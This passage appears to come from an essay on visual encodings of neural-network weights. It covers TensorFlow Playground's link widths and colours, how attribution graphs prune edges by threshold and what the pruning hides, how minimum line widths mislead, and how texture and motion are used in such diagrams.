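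A tool can draw the first token's share of attention as a bar beside each row. Readers judge the length of a bar fairly well, so they could see how much attention is left for the coloured cells. To compare rows by colour as well, they would need one colour-scale limit for the whole matrix instead of one per row.

### Links that show weights

TensorFlow Playground is a website where beginners can train a small neural network in the browser. *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (Smilkov, Carter and colleagues, 2017) describes its display, which resembles a bond diagram with complete links. Each unit is a box, and curves join the boxes of neighbouring layers. A curve's thickness shows the weight's magnitude, and its colour shows the sign. Blue is positive and orange is negative, as Smilkov and Carter explain on the website in *Um, What Is a Neural Network?* The tool can also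 display the exact weight and let the user edit it, as in a copy hosted by City University of Hong Kong.

Each box contains a small heat map of the unit's output for every combination of the network's inputs, which is possible only because there are just two inputs. Like the links, the boxes use orange and blue, so readers have to combine two signs to work out what a link does. For example, where a unit's output is −0.5, its box is orange. If its link to the next unit has a weight of −0.8, the link is orange too, but the product is +0.4, which pushes the next unit towards blue.

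Smilkov and colleagues show that link widths can help diagnose a problem. When they set the learning rate to its maximum, the network failed to classify the data, and its thick links and high-contrast boxes were clues to the cause. A reader can tell that the links are unusually thick only if a given width represents the same weight in every network.

People probably can't read values very precisely from the thickness of a curved line. Perin and colleagues found that people judged speed less accurately from the width of a curved path than from its colour value. A link between distant units also covers more of the screen than an equally thick link between close ones. This may make the longer link look more important, as happens with long words in text heat maps, but nobody seems to have tested it.

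### Attribution graphs and pruned edges

A network the size of a language model has too many weights for this kind of diagram, and a weight doesn't reveal whether the model used the connection for a particular text. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which show how features influenced one another while a model produced one output. The features come from transcoders. In simplified form, the edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the value

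effect = a_s × w_st,

where a_s is the activation of the source on this text, and w_st is the strength of the connection with the model's attention pattern held fixed. If the Golden Gate Bridge feature has an activation of 10 and a connection of 0.3 to a feature for San Francisco, the edge is 3. In another text, where the activation is 1, the edge is 0.3. A Playground link would have the same width in both cases.

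Tools that display these graphs usually draw stronger effects as thicker edges and use colour to show the sign. They can't draw every edge, so they prune the graph first. The pruning method estimates how much each feature influences the output, including indirectly through other features, and keeps the most influential features until they account for a chosen share of the total influence. It then prunes the edges in the same way. In circuit-tracer, an open-source library from 2025, the default shares were 80% for features and 98% for edges.

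A simplified example shows how much the threshold matters. Suppose a target feature has two strong incoming edges, of 5 and 3, and 40 weak ones of 0.05 each, which add up to 2 and bring the total to 10. An 80% threshold keeps only the two strong edges, so the reader can't see that the weak ones together have two thirds of the effect of the second strong edge. A 98% threshold keeps 38 edges and nearly the whole effect, but the picture is much harder to read.

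Pruning by magnitude also hides whether the weak edges have the same sign. If 20 were positive and 20 negative, they would cancel out, but a threshold of 80% would leave the same picture as if they all had the same sign. A tool could distinguish the two cases by merging the pruned edges into one grey stub at each feature and printing their sum beside it.

A missing edge is therefore weak evidence that one feature doesn't affect another. The edge may be just below the threshold, or it may have disappeared along with a pruned feature between the two. The first feature may also have affected the attention pattern, an effect the edges can't show because the method holds that pattern fixed.

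Line widths can exaggerate the weak edges that remain. If an effect of 5 gets a line 10 pixels wide, an effect of 0.05 should get a line a tenth of a pixel wide. A tool that never draws lines thinner than one pixel will make the weaker edge a tenth as wide as the strongest one, though its effect is a hundredth as large. Thirty-eight such edges would make the weak effects look far more important than they are. Using a dashed line for every edge that should be thinner than the minimum would at least show readers that its width is not to scale.

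### Texture and motion

None of the tools described in this section or the previous one uses the density of a texture or the speed of a mark to show how large a value is. Other tools may do so, but most of the perceptual results on texture and motion don't obviously apply to the displays described here.

Where texture and motion appear, they serve other purposes. Wejchert and Tesauro used diagonal hatching for negative weights in their printed figures, where red and blue would both have turned grey. The hatching shows the sign, and the length of the bond still shows the magnitude. Texture is safe for a binary distinction like this because the reader only has to notice whether the hatching is there.

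TensorFlow Playground draws links as dashed lines, and the dashes move while the network trains. They move at the same speed on thick and thin links, so they apparently show only that training is in progress, not how strong a connection is. Smilkov and colleagues' paper explains the width and colour of the links but doesn't mention the dashes.

The more useful movement in both tools is the change in the weights. By watching the bonds of the symmetry network grow, Wejchert and Tesauro noticed that the signs of the weights to the hidden units settled early in training and the relative magnitudes later. Motion here shows when a length changes rather than representing a number, and the reader can stop the animation to judge the length.

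They also designed a still picture of the same process, the trajectory diagram. Each of a unit's weights becomes an arrow along its own spoke of a wheel, and the sum of the arrows gives a point. As the weights change, the point leaves a trace, whose colour can show the network's error. In runs that succeeded, the traces of the two hidden units either matched or went in opposite directions, while in runs that failed, one unit usually took a different path early on. The trace can be printed, but it loses information. If the spokes are evenly spaced, six equal weights cancel out and put the point at the centre, as six weights of zero would.
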